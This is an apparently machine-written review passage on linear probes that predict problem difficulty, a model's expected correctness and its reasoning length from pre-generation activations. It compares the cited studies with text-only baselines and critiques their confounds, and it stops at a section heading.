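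Two of the five other datasets in Easy2Hard-Bench are relevant here. For programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, Ding and colleagues estimated difficulty with Glicko-2, a relative of the Elo ratings in chess, treating each attempt as a game between a contestant and a problem. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, they had no human results, so they applied item response theory to language models' answers.

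Ding and colleagues also asked 50 students which of two GSM8K problems was harder, and the majority agreed with the labels on 94% of pairs. This figure overstates the agreement because Ding and colleagues had searched for the subset of models whose accuracy best reproduced people's rankings, and they excluded pairs whose estimated difficulties were too close to tell apart. As a result of the search, the GSM8K labels are also not purely a measure of how difficult the problems are for models.

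### Probes on 60 models

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted linear probes to these labels using pre-generation activations from 60 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used five-fold cross-validation on 500 problems from each dataset, fitting each probe on four fifths of the problems and testing it on the rest, so that every problem was tested once. For each model, they reported the layer and token position with the highest average Spearman correlation.

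| Dataset | Source of difficulty labels | Best model | Worst model | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | people's results | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.045 |
| Codeforces | people's results | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.066 |
| GSM8K | language models' results | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.020 |

The best probes on all three datasets used models with 70 billion parameters and read layers near the middle. The reported scores are slightly too high because they were also used to choose the layer and position, but later results on separate test questions suggest that the effect on AMC is small.

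The scaling exponent α comes from a fit of the form

1 − ρ = C · N^−α

where ρ is a model's best Spearman correlation, N is its number of parameters and C is a constant. The left side is the gap to a perfect ranking. With α = 0.045, a model with ten times as many parameters has a gap about 10% smaller, so a correlation of 0.84 would rise to about 0.856. Taken literally, halving the gap would require about five million times as many parameters.

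This weak trend also fits the data loosely. Model size accounts for 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap on AMC (R² = 0.40) and 12% on GSM8K. For example, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder scores 0.839 on AMC with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.833 with 32 billion. The small effect of size on AMC is at least as notable as the improvement with size that Lugoloobi and Russell emphasise. Very small models can solve few of the harder problems, yet probes on their activations rank the problems by human difficulty almost as well as probes on the largest models. Apparently a model can represent whatever the probe detects without being able to solve the problems. Size matters more for Codeforces, where the problem statements are long and the spread between models is much wider.

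### Changes during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked the probes while training one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts problems and learns to favor the kinds of attempts that succeed. Accuracy on 500 test problems from MATH, a standard dataset of competition problems, rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They fitted new probes to the version of the model saved after each training step.

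The AMC probes stayed as accurate or improved, especially in the middle layers. The GSM8K probes got worse in most early and middle layers, by up to half in some. After removing the overall trend over training, Lugoloobi and Russell found that model versions with better AMC probes tended to solve more test problems (p < 0.001), while those with better GSM8K probes tended to solve fewer (p = 0.022). They conclude that training strengthens a stable representation of human difficulty and overwrites a noisy representation of model difficulty.

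The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a single training run of a small model, and successive versions differ by only one step, so they are far from independent and the p-values overstate the evidence. The training problems also came from MATH, which resembles the AMC problems and includes some of them. Training on competition problems might preserve information that distinguishes those problems and disturb information about school arithmetic, regardless of who supplied the labels.

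### Separating the labels from the problems

The comparison between AMC and GSM8K has the same weakness. The best correlations on the two datasets differ by about 0.3. Lugoloobi and Russell attribute this gap to the source of the labels, but the datasets also differ in their problems and range of difficulty. AMC problems run from middle-school arithmetic to olympiad combinatorics, while GSM8K problems need only basic arithmetic.

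A narrower range of difficulties lowers the correlation even if the predictor is equally accurate. Suppose a predictor has a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with difficulty. If the spread of difficulties shrinks to two fifths of its original size and the predictor's errors stay the same, the correlation falls to about 0.6. The difference in range could therefore account for the whole gap. Noise in the labels may also contribute. Ding and colleagues give two example GSM8K problems whose difficulties have standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.30, compared with 0.02 to 0.09 for their four AMC examples.

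In February 2026, Lugoloobi and colleagues removed this confound by fitting probes to both kinds of label on the same AMC questions. On 2,975 test questions, the Spearman correlations between the probes' predictions and the human difficulty labels were 0.85 and 0.87 for two Qwen mathematics models and 0.83 to 0.84 for GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning settings. The correlations were lower for each model's own success rate, so human difficulty is easier to decode even when the questions are identical. A small neural network predicted human difficulty no better than the linear probe, which suggests that the linear probe already captures most of the available information.

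Text-only baselines match much of the probes' performance. Question length predicts difficulty poorly, with a correlation of 0.15, but TF-IDF word counts reach 0.72 to 0.74. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of the variation in rank that each predictor accounts for: 52% to 55% for word counts and 69% to 76% for the probes. On this estimate, word counts alone account for between two thirds and four fifths as much variation as the probes.

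The remaining margin is real, but the word-count baseline is weak. It was trained on only a few hundred questions, with no prior information about language, so it could not relate "octagon" to "hexagon" if only "hexagon" appeared in the training questions. It also ignores word order and most of the mathematical structure. One of Ding and colleagues' examples, which asks for the area of a polygon formed by the intersections of two curves given by equations, sounds technical but has a difficulty of only 0.26. The question about the 16 × 16 table uses almost no technical words and is far harder. Someone familiar with competitions might recognise the table question as a typical olympiad problem without working out how to solve it.

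An embedding from an outside model could supply this kind of familiarity, but Lugoloobi and colleagues did not use one as a baseline for human difficulty. The margin of 0.09 to 0.15 over word counts is evidence that the activations contain more than vocabulary, but not that they contain more than a good general representation of the text.

### DeepMath and the effect of topic

In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) obtained similar correlations on DeepMath-103K, a dataset of about 103,000 mathematics problems with difficulty levels from 3 to 9. They fitted linear probes to activations at the last token of the question. The Spearman correlations were 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.87 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

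The labels that Lee and colleagues describe as human annotations came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, according to *DeepMath-103K*. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o Art of Problem Solving's guidelines, asked it to rate each problem six times and averaged the ratings. Several models' accuracy falls as the rated difficulty rises, so the ratings track difficulty to some extent. But GPT-4o based its ratings only on text, so the probes show that one model's activations can predict another model's difficulty ratings. Ding and colleagues tried GPT-4 Turbo as a rater on their own datasets and concluded that it was not a very reliable proxy for human judgement.

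A probe could also identify many of the dataset's easiest problems by their style, because they come from a different source. He et al. kept only problems rated 5 or higher from their main sources, mostly discussions on a mathematics forum, and then added about 8,000 problems at levels 3 to 5 from another collection.

When Lee and colleagues controlled for the problem's topic, its length, and the entropy of the model's first output token, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for that token are, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.10 for Qwen, from 0.87 to 0.43 for the DeepSeek model and from 0.82 to 0.29 for Llama.

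Entropy explains little of this fall. Lee and colleagues report how well entropy predicts difficulty with and without controlling for the probe, and the standard formula for partial correlations implies from these figures that controlling for entropy alone would leave the probes at about 0.79, 0.84 and 0.82. Most of the fall must therefore come from topic and length. Topic is the likelier cause, because length was a poor predictor of difficulty on AMC. Topic is still a legitimate guide to difficulty, since problems in field theory require more knowledge than problems in prealgebra, and a person judging difficulty would take that into account. But it means that much of the probes' success doesn't require any analysis of the particular problem.

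Lee and colleagues then applied the same probes, without retraining, to 500 problems from MATH, which have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The correlations were much lower, at 0.47 for Qwen, 0.25 for the DeepSeek model and 0.41 for Llama. They were almost the same when computed within each of the seven MATH subjects and then averaged (0.49, 0.22 and 0.43). Differences between broad subjects such as algebra and geometry therefore can't explain these correlations, although differences between narrower topics still could.

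### Contest level or the work required

One explanation for these results is that the activations reflect a problem's topic and the level of competition it resembles. Language models train on large amounts of competition mathematics, often labelled with the name of the contest, so they could learn what an AIME problem looks like. They might also have memorised particular problems. He et al. searched the public training data they had collected and found matches, some of them loose, for 90% of the problems in the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC.

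The small effect of model size on AMC fits this explanation, since recognising a kind of problem takes less capability than judging how much work it needs. An experiment in *How Hard is Math?* by Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) also fits it. They trained ModernBERT, a small model for classifying text, to predict difficulty levels on the Art of Problem Solving scale from a problem and a written solution. On new problems from the dataset it had trained on, it chose the exact level 42% to 57% of the time and was usually within one level. On problems from another dataset, its accuracy fell to between 29% and 37%, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six levels, so part of what it had learned was evidently specific to the first dataset. Because ModernBERT saw the solutions as well as the questions, this is not a strict text-only baseline for the probes.

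The other explanation is that the activations contain an assessment of the work a problem requires, such as how many steps it takes or whether the obvious method will fail. The probes' advantage over word counts and their partial transfer within MATH subjects are consistent with this, but neither result rules out a finer recognition of problem types. Probes would provide better evidence if they could rank the difficulty of problems from the same contest, which differ less in level and style. Neither study by Lugoloobi and his co-authors reports this test.

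Results for other signals show why the test is needed. Helzerman and colleagues found that a signal based on the least likely token in a model's written solution had a correlation of about 0.35 to 0.40 with human-rated difficulty across broad sets of problems. The correlation fell below 0.10 among 360 problems from the Putnam, a university competition, even though the difficulty ratings for those problems still had a correlation of 0.80 with contestants' scores.

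A more direct test would vary how much work a problem takes while keeping its topic and wording the same. For example, 8,050 and 8,051 both have four digits, but most people can factorise 8,050 quickly because it is divisible by 2, 5 and 7, whereas 8,051 is 83 × 97. A probe that detects only topic and contest level should give the two factorisation questions nearly the same score. A probe that consistently ranked such pairs correctly would be detecting something about the work people have to do.

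## Expected correctness before an answer begins

The chance that a question is answered correctly depends on the model as well as the question, since two models of similar ability know different facts and make different mistakes. A probe that predicts success could therefore be detecting something the model represents about its own abilities, or it could be detecting that most models get the question wrong. The evidence about which explanation is right differs between factual questions and mathematics.

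### Training a model to forecast its own success

The first large study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), trained commercial models from Anthropic, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The researchers sampled 30 answers from the model for each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and graded them. They then added an output to the model, read at the last token of the question, and trained it to match the share of correct answers.

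The table shows how well the largest model's estimates did on new questions. Broad training added arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. GSM8K, the set of school word problems, was new to the model under both kinds of training.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, broad training | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, broad training |
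|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On trivia the estimates were well calibrated. On new tasks they usually ranked questions better than chance, but the probabilities were often wrong and mostly too low. The clearest example is arithmetic, where the AUROC was higher than on trivia but the Brier score was worse. On LAMBADA the model gave low estimates to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Broad training did not fully correct the estimates, which went from mostly too low to too high on GSM8K.

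The estimates did respond sensibly to the rest of the prompt. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On GSM8K, estimates rose as the prompt included more of a worked solution. They rose less if the solution led to a wrong answer, and fell if it was for a different problem.

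Kadavath and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters along with the new output, so the training may have created the information that the output uses. Their results show that a language model can learn to forecast its success, whereas a probe on an unchanged model tests whether the information was already there.

They also asked whether P(IK) measures self-knowledge or just how hard a question is in general, using two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. There were 650 test questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model gave higher estimates on the questions that only it got right, but the differences were small, so most of what the estimates captured was probably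 common to both models.

### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism without changing the model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Many of these directions, often called features, have a recognisable meaning.

"Do I Know This Entity?" tested Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The paper scored each sparse autoencoder feature by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse when looking for "unknown" features. To find features that worked across all four types of entity, it ranked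 them by their lowest score on any type. The best "known" feature was active on LeBron James, and the best "unknown" feature was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The paper found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

These features also affect the model's behavior. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the activations of the smaller Gemma chat model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and a question about a famous player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction reduced them slightly and made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the activation, but random features added at the same strength served as a comparison. Part of the mechanism involves some attention heads in later layers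 that normally copy facts from the entity's name to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend to the name less when the unknown-entity direction is present.

In a separate search, Ferrando and colleagues examined activations taken after the whole question and before the answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, they found a feature that separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.732, excluding refusals. In ordinary text, the feature is active on sentences such as one reporting that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It seems to represent missing information in general, including information that the model itself lacks.

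### One direction across six models

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a single direction could predict success on many kinds of question. They used six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they chose a layer using 10,000 trivia questions, computed the direction as the difference of class means on other trivia questions, and applied it without refitting to five new datasets. Three of these cover notable people's birth years, the countries that cities are in, and the countries that won Olympic events. The other two are simple arithmetic and GSM8K.

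They compared the direction with two other predictors. One was a logistic regression on an OpenAI text embedding, trained on the same trivia questions. The other was the percentage the model stated when asked how confident it was that it could answer. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Internal direction | Text embedding | Stated confidence | Models for which the direction was best |
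|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 | 1 of 6 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 | 6 of 6 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 | 6 of 6 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 | 5 of 6 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 | 5 of 6 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 2 of 6 |

On the trivia questions, a classifier on the text embeddings predicted correctness better than the internal direction for every model except the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A more flexible decision-tree classifier on the same embeddings reached 0.83 to 0.90 and beat the direction for all six models. The wording of a trivia question therefore carries a lot of information about whether a model will answer it correctly. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the activations, because the direction is a difference of means,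 which is a cruder method than either classifier. A better probe might have closed the gap.

On the new factual datasets, the direction did best in 17 of 18 cases. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of competence that does not come from the meaning of the question. Their results support a weaker claim, because the text classifier was trained only on trivia. Its low scores show that what it learned does not carry over to cities or birth years, but they don't show that the wording of those questions is uninformative. A text classifier trained on questions about cities might predict success on them very well, but the study did not include one.

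The wording of a question can reveal whether a model is able to answer it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that mix easy older facts with events after the model's training data ends. A probe can score well on such a benchmark by detecting that the question mentions 2025. The paper adds obscure older facts to break the link between a question's date and whether the model can answer it.

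About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a fairly good direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of nearly 50,000. But the directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted to smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, except those for cities and notable people. Some of these directions probably reflect quirks of one dataset, which is a reason to trust the trivia direction more than the others.

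### Asking the model how confident it is

In this study, the model's stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, though asking for it is simpler than fitting a probe. The internal direction predicted correctness better than stated confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence had an AUROC within 0.002 of chance (0.5) on all four factual datasets, as would happen if the model stated nearly the same percentage every time.

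Two of the three exceptions come from the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its stated confidence scored 0.913 on arithmetic and 0.598 on GSM8K, while the direction scored 0.835 and 0.499. The third exception, Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, was a difference of only 0.006. A capable model may be able to say that it could get a long multiplication wrong, even when a direction fitted to trivia doesn't detect that risk. The study included only one model of this size, so it is hard to know whether the advantage of probes shrinks as models improve.

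Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, found a similar result with six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. They fitted random forests, which combine many decision trees, to activations at the first token of the answer rather than just before it. On TriviaQA, the best of these classifiers correctly predicted whether the answer was right for 68% to 79% of questions, depending on the model. The confidence that models stated before answering predicted correctness less accurately for every model, by 2 to 15 percentage points. When the models could see their own answer before stating their confidence, Llama 3 8B did better than the classifier (79% against 76%), but the other five still did worse.

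*CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model's confidence before answering is an estimate of P(correct | question), while its confidence afterwards also takes account of the reasoning and the answer. A model can therefore reasonably be 60% confident before it starts and 95% confident once it has checked its result. A fair comparison with a pre-generation probe must use the confidence a model states before it answers.

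The gap between probes and stated confidence also varies by subject. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes improved AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15 on factual recall and logical reasoning, but only modestly on mathematics. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a reasoning model to state the scores of a probe read after its reasoning, which made the stated percentages much better calibrated. Inaccurate stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant information.

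Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions lay at the low end of the direction, below questions that the models attempted and got wrong. This is partly because "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer when the researchers computed the class means used to fit the direction. But the fitting did not separate these replies from other errors, so the more extreme position of the unanswered questions suggests that the direction tracks something like confidence.

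### Success rates in mathematics and code

The trivia direction failed on GSM8K, but probes trained on mathematics can predict success in mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted probes to the expected success rate on AMC competition problems. For the two Qwen mathematics models, the predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the measured rates, compared with 0.47 for word counts (TF-IDF) and 0.27 for question length. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation was 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 0.40 at high effort. These correlations are all well below those for human-rated difficulty on the same problems, which were about 0.85.

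They also predicted yes-or-no outcomes. The mathematics figures in the table are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME. The code figures are for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, where success means at least one of five attempts passed.

| Model | Outcome | Probe AUROC | Word counts | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | mathematics, single attempt | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
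| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | mathematics, majority of 5 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, single attempt | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, majority of 5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | mathematics, single attempt | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | mathematics, majority of 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | mathematics, majority of 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
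| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | mathematics, majority of 5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | code | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | code | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | code | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | code | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The probes usually beat word counts, by 0.05 to 0.20 on mathematics and by at most 0.06 on code. In two rows of the table, a text-only baseline beats the probe. On code, a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.91, but word counts reach 0.86. LiveCodeBench takes problems from several contest sites, and differences in the sites' writing styles may indicate which problems are hard. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) controls for prompt length, a simpler clue, by removing the part of each activation entry that length linearly predicts. Judging by the table, word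 counts are a much stronger baseline on code than length is.

On AMC, the probes for GPT-OSS-20B also predicted its failures better than the human difficulty labels did, at every level of effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has its own notion of difficulty, distinct from the human one. The result does show that the probes detect more than human difficulty, but they had an advantage over the human labels because they were trained on the model's own successes and failures. A text-only predictor trained on the same outcomes is a fairer comparison, and so a better test of whether the information is internal.

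### Reasoning effort and the fall in AUROC

As the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B increases from low to medium to high, the average AUROC for predicting success on mathematics from its pre-generation activations falls from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.64, while accuracy rises from 86.6% to 92.0%. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes the success signal less accessible in those activations.

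Their results for each dataset make this interpretation doubtful. The failure counts below are calculated from the reported accuracies and test set sizes.

| Test set | Failures, low to high effort | Probe AUROC: low, medium, high | Word counts: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 670 to 400 | 0.848, 0.842, 0.855 | 0.771, 0.781, 0.783 |
| GSM8K | 132 to 74 | 0.767, 0.660, 0.680 | 0.670, 0.580, 0.627 |
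| AIME 2025 | 18 to 2 | 0.731, 0.600, 0.375 | 0.602, 0.528, 0.339 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 1,181 to 485 | 0.793, 0.735, 0.691 | 0.692, 0.649, 0.625 |

The accuracies of 86.6% and 92.0% are for MATH alone, where the AUROC does not fall. About four fifths of the fall in the average AUROC comes from the AIME, where the model fails only 2 of 30 problems at high effort. Pairing each failure with each of the 28 successes gives 56 pairs, and the probe ordered 21 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.375. A random ranking would often score as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7.

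At high effort, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the average score from 0.64 to 0.76, which Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret as evidence that the signal survives in nonlinear form. This increase also came from the AIME, where the network scored 0.858 by ordering about 48 of the 56 pairs correctly. On MATH and GSM8K, which have many more failures, it did worse than the linear probe.

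AMC provides better evidence of a decline, because it has hundreds of failures at every setting and the probe's AUROC still falls by 0.10. But word counts get worse too, and they and the probe both lose 35% of their advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5). Correlations with the success rate also fall between low and high effort, by 31% for the probe, 40% for word counts and 37% for question length. Word counts don't depend on the activations, so they would have kept their accuracy if the only change were that the activations had become harder to read. The more likely explanation is that success at high effort is harder to predict from anything available beforehand.

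Noisy labels are one reason. Each label for GPT-OSS-20B is based on five attempts, and at high effort many success rates are probably close to 1. Suppose the true rates for two questions are 0.90 and 0.98. The model would get all five attempts right on both questions 53% of the time. The two questions would then have the same label, so a predictor couldn't learn from those labels how to rank them.

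The failures that remain at higher reasoning effort may also be less predictable. At low effort, a model fails on many problems for reasons visible in the question, such as an advanced topic or a long calculation. If more reasoning solves most of these problems, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from mistakes during the reasoning, which are hard to predict from the question.

The information may still have become less accessible to the probe. On MATH, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort are both 91.4% accurate, but the probe scores 0.74 for the DeepSeek model and about 0.85 for GPT-OSS-20B. Because the accuracies are equal, the number of failures can't explain the difference, but the DeepSeek model's failures might be more random. A direct test would use activations recorded at low effort to predict outcomes at high effort. If they predicted those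 outcomes better than activations recorded at high effort, the representation would have changed. Otherwise, the outcomes themselves would be the more likely cause.

### Factual recall and multi-step reasoning

A model answers a factual question mostly by recalling a stored fact. By the last token of the question, the middle layers have had a chance to retrieve that fact, and the activation can reflect whether retrieval succeeded. On a multi-step problem, success also depends on text the model has yet to write. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it solves the problem 74% of the time. If every problem in a set were like this, even a perfect estimate of the success rate would have an AUROC of 0.5 for a single attempt, because the estimate would be the same for every problem and chance would determine which attempts succeeded.

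The predictable features of a multi-step problem, such as its topic and number of steps, are often visible to any competent reader. This suggests that a model's own activations should predict its success better than other sources do mainly on factual questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's activations on the same question. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three factual datasets and two mathematical ones.

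Across all questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness little or no better than another model's activations did. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a signal about one model's success is a good substitute for a signal about the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the probes they had trained on all questions and tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions in this subset, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They had no advantage on the mathematical ones. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as expected if it comes from retrieval.

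This test probably exaggerates the advantage. Where the models disagree, any information that the other model's activations carry about its own success leads to the wrong prediction. But this can happen only if activations contain model-specific information, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that they do. Model-specific information also matters less than general ability. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two large models to judge answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did.

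Text-only predictors show a similar contrast. In *HARISSA* (2026), a small classifier given only the question predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. Part of the BBH result may come from recognising which task a question belongs to. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models that had to write down conclusions from a set of premises. A baseline with four features, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every pre-answer probe when the test data differed from the training data.

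Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a direction fitted to trivia predicted success on GSM8K at near-chance levels, but this is weaker evidence for the contrast than it appears. The three examples in their prompt gave only a final number, so the models answered without written working and got 11% to 44% right. The result therefore concerns arithmetic without written steps rather than long reasoning. It also reflects a failure to transfer from trivia, because a direction fitted to GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of outcomes correctly with a simple threshold, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. (These figures appear to weight successes and failures equally.) In the experiments of Lugoloobi and colleagues, where the models wrote out their working, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.72 on GSM8K for the larger Qwen mathematics model. Activations carry information about success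 in mathematics, but mostly along different directions than for facts, and so far there is no good evidence that this information is specific to the model.

### Whether the factual signal is familiarity with the entity

A model answers questions about famous people more accurately than questions about obscure ones, so a probe could predict success on factual questions by detecting how familiar the name is. The highest and lowest probe scores for one of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested fit this explanation. Among the birth years the model got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and that of the actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest. Among its wrong answers, the one for A. A. Milne had one of the highest scores and was off by ten years.

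Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined errors about familiar entities. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may answer correctly that he studied there, and wrongly that he was born there. To find errors of this kind, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated with the subject if the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. In unassociated errors, the model usually knew little about the subject and was guessing.

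For Llama 3 8B, methods that detect false answers from internal signals separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. They barely separated associated errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69. The selection method contributes to this gap because it picks out errors that depend on the subject about as strongly as correct answers do.

Overall scores can hide this weakness, because most errors in the data were unassociated (7,381, against 1,406 associated ones). The AUROC for all errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by the number of errors of each kind. A detector that scored 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones would have an overall AUROC of 0.85. All six trivia scores for the internal direction are lower than that, so they could come from a signal that mostly measures familiarity.

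Some evidence suggests that models represent more than familiarity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested four Polish models on well-known, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Internal signals separated the well-known names from the obscure ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. Separating correct from incorrect answers about the well-known names was harder, but the best probe reached 0.93. Each model was tested on only 168 well-known names. Some of these were no doubt better known than others, so differences in familiarity could explain part of the correctness result.

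Asking several questions about the same person would hold fame constant. If the model correctly answered only one of two questions about Obama, such as where he studied and where he was born, a probe that gave both questions similar scores would be detecting the name. A probe that scored the correctly answered question higher across such pairs would have to use information about the particular fact, which is closer to what an estimate of expected correctness requires.

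## Reasoning length anticipated from the question

A reasoning model may write a few hundred tokens about one problem and more than ten thousand about another. On mathematics problems, linear probes can predict much of this variation before the model writes anything. The paper that reported this result concludes that models plan how long to reason. But models tend to write more about harder problems, and probes can decode difficulty, so the length predictions could reflect little more than difficulty.

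### A probe for the number of reasoning tokens

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and four distilled models (Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1). They fitted a probe to the activation at the marker that opens the chain of thought, to predict how many reasoning tokens would follow. They fitted it on nine tenths of the problems in MATH and tested it on the rest.

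Their method was Lasso regression, which minimises

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + α Σ |wⱼ|

where y is the number of reasoning tokens and wⱼ are the individual weights. Unlike the ridge penalty, the Lasso penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only some of the activation's entries.

The correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 across model sizes, and 0.84 in the paper's main example. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave similar results. Deeper layers gave more accurate predictions, whereas the best probes for human-rated difficulty used layers near the middle of the largest models.

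Sheng and colleagues also examined how activations change as problems get harder. For each MATH level i from 2 to 5, they subtracted the average activation for level 1 from the average for level i:

rᵢ = mᵢ − m₁

The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, was about 0.99 in the layer where they agreed most. The vectors were also longer at harder levels, roughly in proportion to how many more tokens the model wrote at each level than at level 1. Sheng and colleagues concluded that the model sets the amount of reasoning before it starts and represents that amount as the size of a single vector.

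However, they calculated these vectors using only the difficulty levels, not reasoning length. If human-rated difficulty lies along one direction in the activations, as the AMC probes suggest, the averages should move along that direction as the level rises. Average reasoning length also rises with the level. With only four vectors per layer, two quantities that both increase will usually look closely related, whether or not one controls the other.

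The cosine similarities are also high partly because all four vectors are measured from the same level-1 average. Suppose the averages for levels 1, 2 and 3 are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3.3, 0.3). Then r₂ and r₃ have a cosine similarity of 0.996, although the step from level 2 to level 3 is at 45 degrees to r₂. This matters less if the vectors grow a lot from one level to the next, because the later steps must then point in roughly the same direction. The growth is therefore better evidence of a common direction than the cosine similarities alone.

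### How much the difficulty level could explain

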